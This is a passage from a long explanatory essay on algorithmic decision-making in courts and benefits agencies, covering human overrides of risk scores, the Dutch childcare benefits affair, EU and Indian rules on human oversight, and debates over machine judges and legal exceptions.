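Even good examples cover only cases that somebody has already thought of. When a new kind of case appears, there is no majority opinion to match, so the model has to extend what it learned from earlier cases. A person has to look at the new case to tell whether the model has done this well.

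## Does a human with the power to overrule the machine solve the problem?

Agencies usually deal with unforeseen cases by letting a person overrule the program. The classic argument for this comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula and predict that he will stay home. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include them, just as the heating-grant form had no box for a fire.

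In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would succeed on parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, so he did not conclude that experts should overrule formulas freely. The results were much the same in later reviews, which covered more than a hundred comparisons. Experts had no clear advantage even when they also had information that the formula lacked, such as an interview.

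Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had objected in 1942 to applying such statistics to individuals at all. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. In his view, that person either will or won't reoffend, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. Nobody knows all the causes, however, so a parole board can only ask whether its own knowledge of the prisoner predicts better than the formula.

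### Too many exceptions

In 1989 Meehl returned to the broken-leg example with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. They agreed that a clinician who detects a rare fact may beat the formula, but predictions were more accurate overall when people relied on the formula alone. Their explanation, as quoted in CogSci Summaries, an online collection of notes on research papers, was that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

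Suppose a formula decides correctly for 80% of people. A reviewer who overrules it at random will replace a right answer with a wrong one four times out of five. To improve on the formula, she has to overrule it in cases where it is more likely to be wrong than right. A fact that raises the chance of error from 20% to 40% is relevant, but it doesn't justify overruling the formula, which is still 60% likely to be right.

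A broken leg easily passes this test because the observer can verify it and everybody knows how it affects a trip to the cinema, but neither is true of a prisoner's manner in an interview. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with Pennsylvania's parole board, which considers people with maximum sentences of two years or more once they have served half. Each of these prisoners has some feature that no formula records, so a board member who looks for a reason to make an exception can always find one.

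### Bail judges who overrule a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well judges choose when to overrule an algorithm. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else.

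The judges could overrule the tool for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people it would have detained and detained 12% of the people it would have released. But they did pay attention to it, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

A judge may overrule a tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, not because she misjudged anyone's risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

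Some of those 80 were in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe whether they would have missed court or committed a new offence if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score. The researchers could follow the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone.

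An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. This implies that the people they detained were, on average, lower risk than the people they released.

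The better and worse judges overruled the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and criminal records. They differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. The worse judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors on file, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, whereas the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

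The researchers also studied how judges' decisions changed after they heard a case in which someone on release had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime. Such a case is alarming, but it has almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk. Over the following four shifts, the worse judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. The worse judges were treating a vivid event as if it were evidence about the other defendants before them.

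Letting only the better judges overrule the tool would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Years of experience, a law degree and political party made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the better group, though former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in it. A judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict those in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to rely on.

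These judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. Somebody who talked to the defendant for an hour might find more unusual facts that really do make the algorithm's prediction wrong. The study also counts only missed court dates and new arrests, because the law allowed the judges to consider nothing else. It doesn't show whether they could recognise a case in which following a rule would be unjust.

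A randomised experiment gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares bail decisions made with and without recommendations from another tool. In 20.7% of the cases decided without them, the tool would have recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant on a signed promise. Seeing the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate, but the tool alone would have done worse than the judge. The two studies may differ partly because this tool was generally harsher than the judge, which counts against it here, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant.

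### Sentencing in Virginia

A judge passing sentence has several lawful aims, whereas bail judges in that city had only one. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

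Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, which raises their scores, but Virginia's judges tended to be lenient with them. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A researcher who measured only reoffending would count that leniency as an error, though many people would call it fair. The Virginia results therefore show that a score for one aim will have a limited effect on people pursuing several, not that judges are bad at predicting.

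Judges also have reasons to follow a score that are unrelated to the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the judge's own risk in making a decision, presumably because a judge who releases somebody on a tool's advice can share the blame if it goes wrong.

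Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. The judges' decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A judge who fears bad press may follow a harsh recommendation even when she has good reason to overrule it.

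People do not always defer to a program. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

### When conditions change

We might expect overrides to help more when a tool is out of date, but none of these field studies tested this. Angelova and colleagues studied a well-maintained bail tool, which the city had developed on local defendants and updated several times. Their data end in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person interviews and the city suspended the tool, so the data exclude the period's largest change in conditions.

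A simple calculation gives some support to the idea that human overrides help when conditions change. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 people, 60 of whom would reoffend if released. A judge who releases 20 of them at random will, on average, be wrong about 12 and right about 8. Ten years later, crime has fallen, and only 30 of every 100 people the tool recommends detaining would reoffend. If the judge still releases 20 at random, she will be wrong about 6 and right about 14. Her overrides have become useful even though she hasn't noticed the change.

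A change in risk makes an override more likely to be right only if the two go in the same direction, such as a lenient override when risk has fallen. Suppose the risk among people the tool would release has fallen from 20% to 10%. A judge who detains 20 of them at random would now be wrong in 18 cases on average, up from 16. In the bail study, the judges' harsh overrides slightly outnumbered their lenient ones, so a fall in crime would not have made all their overrides more accurate.

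To do better than luck, a person has to notice the change. The worse bail judges reacted to a single violent case as if defendants in general had become more dangerous. But arrests in Chicago fell over decades, with no single event that a judge would remember. People are therefore more likely to help when a change is sudden and public, such as a lockdown or a new statute, than when it is gradual. They also need to know what the tool leaves out, and the Dutch probation officers who trusted OxRec didn't know this.

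Even a judge who notices the change can correct only her own cases. If every score is too high, repairing the tool is better than hoping that each judge will make the same correction. The judge's most useful response may be to report the problem to someone who can fix it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

People can also apply a rule as rigidly as any program. In the Netherlands, parents can receive an allowance that covers much of the cost of registered childcare. The tax service pays it in advance and settles the account after the year ends. Parents pay the rest themselves and must be able to prove that they paid it.

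For most of the 2010s, the tax service interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her whole share lost her right to the year's allowance and had to repay it all. If childcare cost €12,000 and the allowance was €10,000, a parent with receipts for only €11,500 would have kept €9,583 under a proportional calculation and owed €417. Under the strict interpretation, she owed €10,000. Repayment demands like this, many of which followed fraud investigations, pushed thousands of families into serious debt.

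The tax service used a risk model to select applications for officials to check by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why the model had selected a file. They therefore had little chance of noticing the model's mistakes.

The all-or-nothing rule itself came from people reading a statute. For years, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the rule when parents appealed. The statute said that a person who had to repay an allowance owed the amount in full, and the judges thought this left no room to consider hardship. They could read every parent's file, and no computer stopped them from deciding otherwise, but under their interpretation a parent's circumstances made no legal difference.

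On 23 October 2019, the court reversed its position and held that a parent who had paid part of the cost could receive a proportional allowance, and that the tax service could take a parent's circumstances into account before reclaiming the money. Parliament had not changed the relevant wording in the meantime. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the tax service, the legislature and the administrative courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". In November 2021, the court published a review of its own decisions, in which it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

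The 2019 decisions suggest that the words of the law allowed more than one reading. This weakens the defence that the judges did what Judge Gray thought a court should do, and left it to the legislature to change a harsh law. Precedent made the mistake harder to correct, because lower courts and officials had good reason to follow the highest court. The judges eventually changed their minds without anybody rewriting the law, which would not be possible with an encoded rule, but it took them most of a decade. Officials were also slow to stop Robodebt.

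### The right to a human decision

European law gives people some protection against decisions that no human has considered. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and other criminal justice authorities.

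The word "solely" seems to let an organisation easily avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

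After the SCHUFA judgment, the person at the end of the process must be able to change the result in practice. But the court was interpreting the law, and its judgment is not evidence that reviewers with this freedom make better decisions. Most of the bail judges had that freedom and did worse than the score.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend, help decide who gets public benefits, or help judges apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. The agency using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

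None of this is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses just described, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

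The same regulation weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The specific requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, and that requirement matters more for courts and benefits offices.

It is also unclear which tools the Act covers. The Dutch inspectorate classed OxRec as an AI system because its developers had fitted the formula to data, but it did not class the three tools for sexual offences as AI because people had written their scoring rules. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), find this distinction unconvincing, since all four tools are based on statistical research. A broad definition would cover much of everyday statistics, while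 a narrow one could leave out scores that affect a person's liberty. They expect that the Court of Justice will have to settle the question.

The definition matters even more for encoded rules. The Act's preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people. Bijlsma and colleagues think lawmakers had simple software in mind, such as a program that sorts a database. But a calculator that adds up monthly wages or divides a yearly income by 26 is also simple. A European version of Robodebt might therefore fall outside the Act's duty of human oversight, although the GDPR could still apply.

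There is no evidence yet that these duties improve decisions, because no agency has had to comply with them. The bail study suggests that the content of the training will matter. Warning judges not to trust a score too much would probably have led most of them to make worse decisions, because they already overruled it too readily. Teaching them which facts predict misconduct, and which only seem to, might have helped.

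### Hardship clauses

A hardship clause lets an official set aside or soften a rule when applying it would be seriously unfair, so it writes Aristotle's idea of equity into the statute. In 2020 the Dutch parliament amended the benefits law in this spirit, allowing the tax service to compensate the parents hit hardest by its strict approach.

A clause that allows exceptions for hardship requires an official to find out about the hardship, decide whether it is serious enough, and take responsibility for the exception. A program can't do this for her and may prevent her from doing it, as happened when software kept cancelling Australian job seekers' payments. The clause is therefore of little use unless somebody also changes the software and staff instructions, and gives officials time to read the file.

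A hardship clause could also lead benefits officials to make too many exceptions. They might favor people who argue well over those who never ask. An agency can guard against this by recording the reasons for each exception and comparing similar cases. If the same hardship keeps appearing, the legislature can write an exception into the rule, as the British government eventually did for people with two paydays in one month.

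### India's draft rules for courts

India has proposed stricter limits on courts' use of AI. In June 2026 its Supreme Court published a draft of the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* and invited comments until 15 July. Under the draft, AI may only assist, and judges alone decide questions of "law, fact and justice". No judge may base an outcome solely on an AI system's output, and an officer who makes a wrong decision can't use the system's errors as an excuse.

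The draft defines a "human in the loop" as somebody who must review, supervise and verify the output and who keeps the final decision. But another provision, which requires officers to take reasonable care to verify an output before using it, lets the responsible officer skip the check if she records her reasons in writing. Judges would still have to evaluate for themselves any output about a verdict or sentence. The waiver could matter for legal research, because AI tools sometimes invent precedents.

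A total ban would stop courts from using risk scores for any purpose, including deciding bail, predicting reoffending and assessing a witness's credibility, and no authority could relax it. Judges could no longer defer to a score, and courts could not import a formula from another country. The ban would also give up any improvement that a well-tested local score might bring. The American bail study suggests that this could be a real loss, but its result may not hold for Indian judges and defendants.

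The draft otherwise encourages AI. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, so a court that refuses to allow a tool must give written reasons. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents lawyers who file cases at the Court, urged caution about using AI in the courts. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft in late November 2026, so there is no record yet of how often officers skip the check.

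## Should a machine be allowed to depart from the law?

Suppose a program could tell as reliably as a good judge when a rule would give a bad result. It would recommend paying the heating grant to the woman whose house burned down and refusing it to the dentist. The town would still have to decide whether the program may pay her itself or must leave the exception to a person. Judge Gray raised the same question about human judges in his dissent in *Riggs v. Palmer*.

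Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates this question from "easy" problems such as accuracy and transparency, which may be difficult but people can at least imagine solving. The hard problem is whether a machine's decision should count as law in the full sense, even if the machine reproduces human legal reasoning perfectly.

### The persuasion test

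Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that a machine should be judged only by its results. He proposes a competition in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do.

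An opinion is persuasive only if it gets the evaluators to agree with the result, not just admire the writing. Volokh prefers this to a test of correctness because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct. He also thinks a program that could write winning briefs would need little change to become a judge. It would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and issue the one it estimated was most likely to persuade.

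The test lets the program do more than apply strict rules, because the organisers can ask the panel which decisions are the most compassionate as well as legally sound. Volokh argues that a program that wins can deliver compassionate judgments, whether or not a machine can be compassionate. On this view, a machine that makes good exceptions should have the same authority to make them as the judge it replaces. In the United States, he would first want a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution assumes that judges are human.

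Cost and delay are a large part of Volokh's case. Many people cannot afford a lawyer or wait years for a decision, and he suspects that they would accept a machine that solved these problems. The Nation (2026) reports that Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, has made a similar argument about legal assistance, saying that AI can "drive costs way down".

Human justice is also uneven. Judges may favour attractive people, lawyers who are their friends, or litigants with sad but irrelevant life stories. To test a program for bias, an examiner can run the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race and resetting the program in between, but nobody can reliably test a human judge this way.

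Others want machine judges because they expect the machines not to make exceptions. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome machine judges. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. People can ask it for an opinion before they act. An evaluator who admired Judge Earl's decision about the murdering heir would probably vote against Judge.AI. Volokh accepts that different panels would choose different machines, and that the choice might remain political.

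Volokh's test is weakest on rare cases. It replaces many evaluations with one, which he compares to a law firm that stops checking a junior lawyer's drafts once it makes her a partner. If one case in 200 needs an exception, a test of ten randomly chosen cases has about a 95% chance of including none of them (0.995<sup>10</sup>). The organisers can deliberately add unusual cases, but only of kinds they have thought of. Volokh would also rerun the test every three years on the newest programs. That would catch a gradual change far sooner than New York did with its bail tool, but it would not help the first applicant in a new situation, such as one whose house burned down.

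Writing a convincing opinion is also only the last part of a judge's work. A judge first has to find out what happened, often by questioning people, and the law then determines which further facts to ask about. The fire, for example, comes to light only if someone asks the woman where the 39,000 came from. Volokh agrees that this takes different skills and proposes a separate test, in which programs and judges assess recorded testimony in cases where the organisers know the truth. This would measure how well a program detects lies and contradictions, but not whether it asks the right questions, because somebody else would have chosen them.

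### A judge who could be the defendant

Some critics would reject machine judges even if the machines outperformed people on every measurable result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that whoever judges should be someone who could also be judged, and say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their clearest example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant, which makes the verdict a form of self-rule in which people answer to their equals.

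Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later applied role-reversibility to mercy. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they argue that mercy is easier when people could change places, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

Volokh would answer that a prisoner released a year early gets the same year of freedom whoever decided it. Human judges also fall short of the ideal that a judge could face the same treatment as the people judged, since a judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to need a heating grant. The ideal may matter mostly as a safeguard, because people are less likely to be cruel if they could be treated the same way. A program has no comfortable position of its own to protect, so other safeguards might work as well for it, though the people who build and commission it may have such a position.

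The argument is stronger for mercy than for equity. Mercy spares somebody a penalty that the law rightly imposes, and this plausibly means more coming from a person who could have needed mercy too. Paying the woman's heating grant would be equity rather than mercy, because the town created the grant for people as poor as she is. If a machine recognised this correctly, it is hard to see what she would lose by not hearing it from a clerk.

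### Right results without reasons

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to machine judges on grounds that apply to every decision, merciful or not. Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict, word for word, the opinion any human judge would write, using only statistical patterns in texts. People make it a judge, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

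When Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully say only that certain patterns of letters tend to go with certain others. This explains how it produced the order but gives Tom no reason why he ought to pay. If a human judge told him she had ruled against him because she had missed lunch, Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave. The monster could still replace an economist, because economists' forecasts already rest on correlations.

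The monster's written opinion would contain the same legal reasons as a good judge's. Afrouzi replies that those reasons played no part in the decision, and that this matters most when nobody can say beforehand which outcome is right. In those cases, the loser has to accept the result partly because of how the court reached it, and a court that decides from reasons can defend its method better than one that relies on correlations. A human judge could reconsider every case from the beginning, but that would make the machine redundant.

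Volokh points out that people often can't say with confidence why they reached a judgment either. The war crimes experiment supports him, since the defendant's character seems to have influenced the judges and none of them mentioned it. Afrouzi answers that this would discredit human judges without strengthening the case for machines, and that people can reason consciously about what ought to happen, regardless of what happens in their neurons.

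The argument assumes that present kinds of AI will always decide by correlation, however much they improve. This assumption is easier to dispute for models that work through a case in writing before they answer. An engineer could change one reason in what the model writes, such as the purpose of the heating grant, and see whether the decision changed. If it did, the reason would be helping to produce the decision, even though every step was arithmetic. GPT-4o's behaviour in the flour experiment supports Afrouzi, because the model gave different reasons under different ethical theories and refused each time. Newer models might do better on such a test, but a critic could still deny that passing it amounts to deciding for a reason.

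Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, uses a similar argument to limit the role of software in court decisions. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he holds that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend, so software may support a decision but may not replace that reasoning. A judge could presumably adopt an exception that a program had suggested, provided she worked out her own reasons for it.

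### From equitable to codified justice

Even if nobody bans exceptions, machines could also make them rarer. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) distinguishes equitable justice, which depends on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) explains that codified justice emphasises measurement, objectivity and standard treatment, and that AI systems tend to promote it. Re and Solow-Niederman think that as machines make standard treatment easier to provide, people will come to expect it, which will make machines more attractive.

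Suppose the town's law lets clerks pay anyone in serious hardship. The program checks an income in a second, while a hardship claim takes a clerk an hour. After a few years the hardship clause looks like the cause of every delay, so the council replaces it with a fixed list of qualifying events: fire, flood and bereavement. The program can apply the list, but people in serious hardship for any other reason now get nothing.

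The change may also affect who becomes a judge. Crootof cites a prediction by Re and Solow-Niederman that the job will lose its appeal if it consists mainly of applying standard rules. The people who remain may be less willing to question a program.

Some courts already discourage departures. Chesterman (2022) describes Chinese systems that show judges similar cases before they decide and issue an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed outcome differs significantly from past data. Such a warning could help a judge who has misread the facts. But it is based on past outcomes, so a judge would get the same warning for a justified exception as for a mistake, and a cautious judge might abandon both.

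Some people would not regret a move to codified justice, because a fixed list treats everyone on it alike. Re and Solow-Niederman worry that machine justice will become harder to understand and leave people feeling alienated. They think the most promising response is for government to do more to shape the market for these systems. Crootof warns that profit-seeking firms now too often decide which rules and values go into the software.

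### How a program can freeze the law

Judges change the law by departing from it, and machines that repeat past decisions could slow this down. Suppose the town refuses the grant to 200 people a year because they received insurance money, and all of them go to a tribunal with 20 judges. Eighteen of the judges count the money as income, but the other two think the council cannot have meant that, and they award the grant in about 20 cases a year. The town appeals against one of these awards, and a higher court must decide what "income" means. If it agrees with the two judges, its ruling protects all 200 applicants the following year. Later courts can extend the ruling to student loans or money collected for a funeral.

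Now suppose a program decides all 200 cases and follows the majority of past decisions. It refuses everyone, so the town has no award to appeal against, and lawyers have no conflicting decisions to cite.

The record also becomes more one-sided. Five years of decisions by the human judges contained 900 refusals and 100 awards, so a program fitted to them would estimate the chance of an award at 10%. After five more years of automatic refusals, the record contains 1,900 refusals and still only 100 awards. If an engineer refits the program to all 2,000 decisions, its estimate falls to 5%, although nobody has reconsidered the question.

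Crootof uses the term "technological-legal lock-in" for the general problem that rules and procedures become more permanent once they are written into software. Bureaucratic inertia and lobbying protect the software from change, as they protect old statutes, and the software's effects are harder to see. Retraining the software would help, but Crootof thinks it will not happen often enough unless the law requires and funds it.

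Letting a human override the program may not solve this. Such systems usually reserve human discretion for unusual cases. But when society changes, an unfair result can become common, and a reviewer looking for unusual cases will see only routine ones. Judges may also lose the skill of deciding without the program, or come to regard its limits as natural. Crootof accepts that a society may sometimes want to fix a rule in place, as it does with a constitution, but software written today would bind later voters too.

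But the law can change without lower judges departing from it if people challenge decisions against them, as happened in *Riggs v. Palmer* and in Deanna Amato's case over Robodebt. Even when a completely rigid program makes the decisions, the law can still change if people who lose can appeal to a court that is free to disagree.

That protection depends on people appealing, which few will do over a small grant, and on the higher court not using the same program. Volokh suggests that appeals might become unnecessary, since a program would gain little by reviewing its own work. The replacements he proposes every three years would then have to do most of the updating. The evaluators could bring new attitudes to each round, but they would see test cases chosen for them instead of complaints from people who had lost.

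### One policy in every court

Posner and Saran worry that strict machines would damage the rule of law, because the law could lose public support if nobody softened its harshest results. Their experiments did not test this, because they measured decisions rather than public reactions.

Crootof cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. Public attitudes to new technology can change quickly. Volokh notes that 26% of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation in a 1969 poll, compared with 60% in 1978.

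A machine that departs from the law raises the opposite problem. When one judge refuses to apply a cap on damages, one injured person receives more money and the other side can appeal. If every court uses the same program and it classifies the cap as unjust, the cap no longer applies in any court, although no legislator voted to repeal it. Crootof points out that a mistake would spread in the same way.

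Uniform exceptions are at least easier to notice than scattered ones, and a legislature can respond to them. Volokh would also let elected politicians, or evaluators they appoint, choose the programs, and would allow an all-human council to decide the most divisive questions. This could give a machine's policies about as much democratic backing as an appointed judge's. But that backing would mean little if the developer could alter the program afterwards. The Nation objects that AI justice is largely a closed commercial product that its owners can "tweak in secret".

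Voters don't elect a program to make policy, which is a good reason to let it find exceptions but not authorise them. Suppose a program detects that ten refused applicants have lost their houses to fire. It could pause the refusals and propose an exception. Once an official or the council had approved and published the exception, the program would apply it to everyone in the same position. This would keep most of the speed and consistency of automated decisions, and voters could still remove the people who changed the policy. It would work less well for a person whose situation is unique, because she would have to wait for the official.

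### Can a litigant sue the judge?

In August 2026, a US federal court considered whether a judge is liable for handing a decision to a machine. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on artificial intelligence for a ruling in his case.

American judges are immune from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The immunity does not cover nonjudicial acts or acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". The man argued that both exceptions applied because the judge had delegated the entire decision.

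Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute concerned a case before the state judge. The man had also cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI. Volokh explained in Reason that immunity would protect the state judge from this lawsuit even if the allegation were true.

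A practical argument for this result is that if immunity depended on how a judge had reached her decision, anyone who lost a case could allege that she had used AI and demand to see her records. But immunity exists largely so that judges can decide independently without fear of being sued, which gives little reason to protect a judge who let AI decide for her.

The ruling does not make a machine's decision valid. Reason notes that litigants can still object on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. But they would first have to find out that the judge had used AI, and an appeal court might still uphold the judge's decision if it was legally correct. Justice Opperman's reasoning in South Africa implies that the absence of a human decision-maker would itself breach the right to a fair hearing.

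A legislature that let a program depart from the law would therefore need to name a person who must answer for its departures. India's draft rules already do this where AI assists. Holding someone responsible would be harder where the program decides alone, because that person may never have seen the case.
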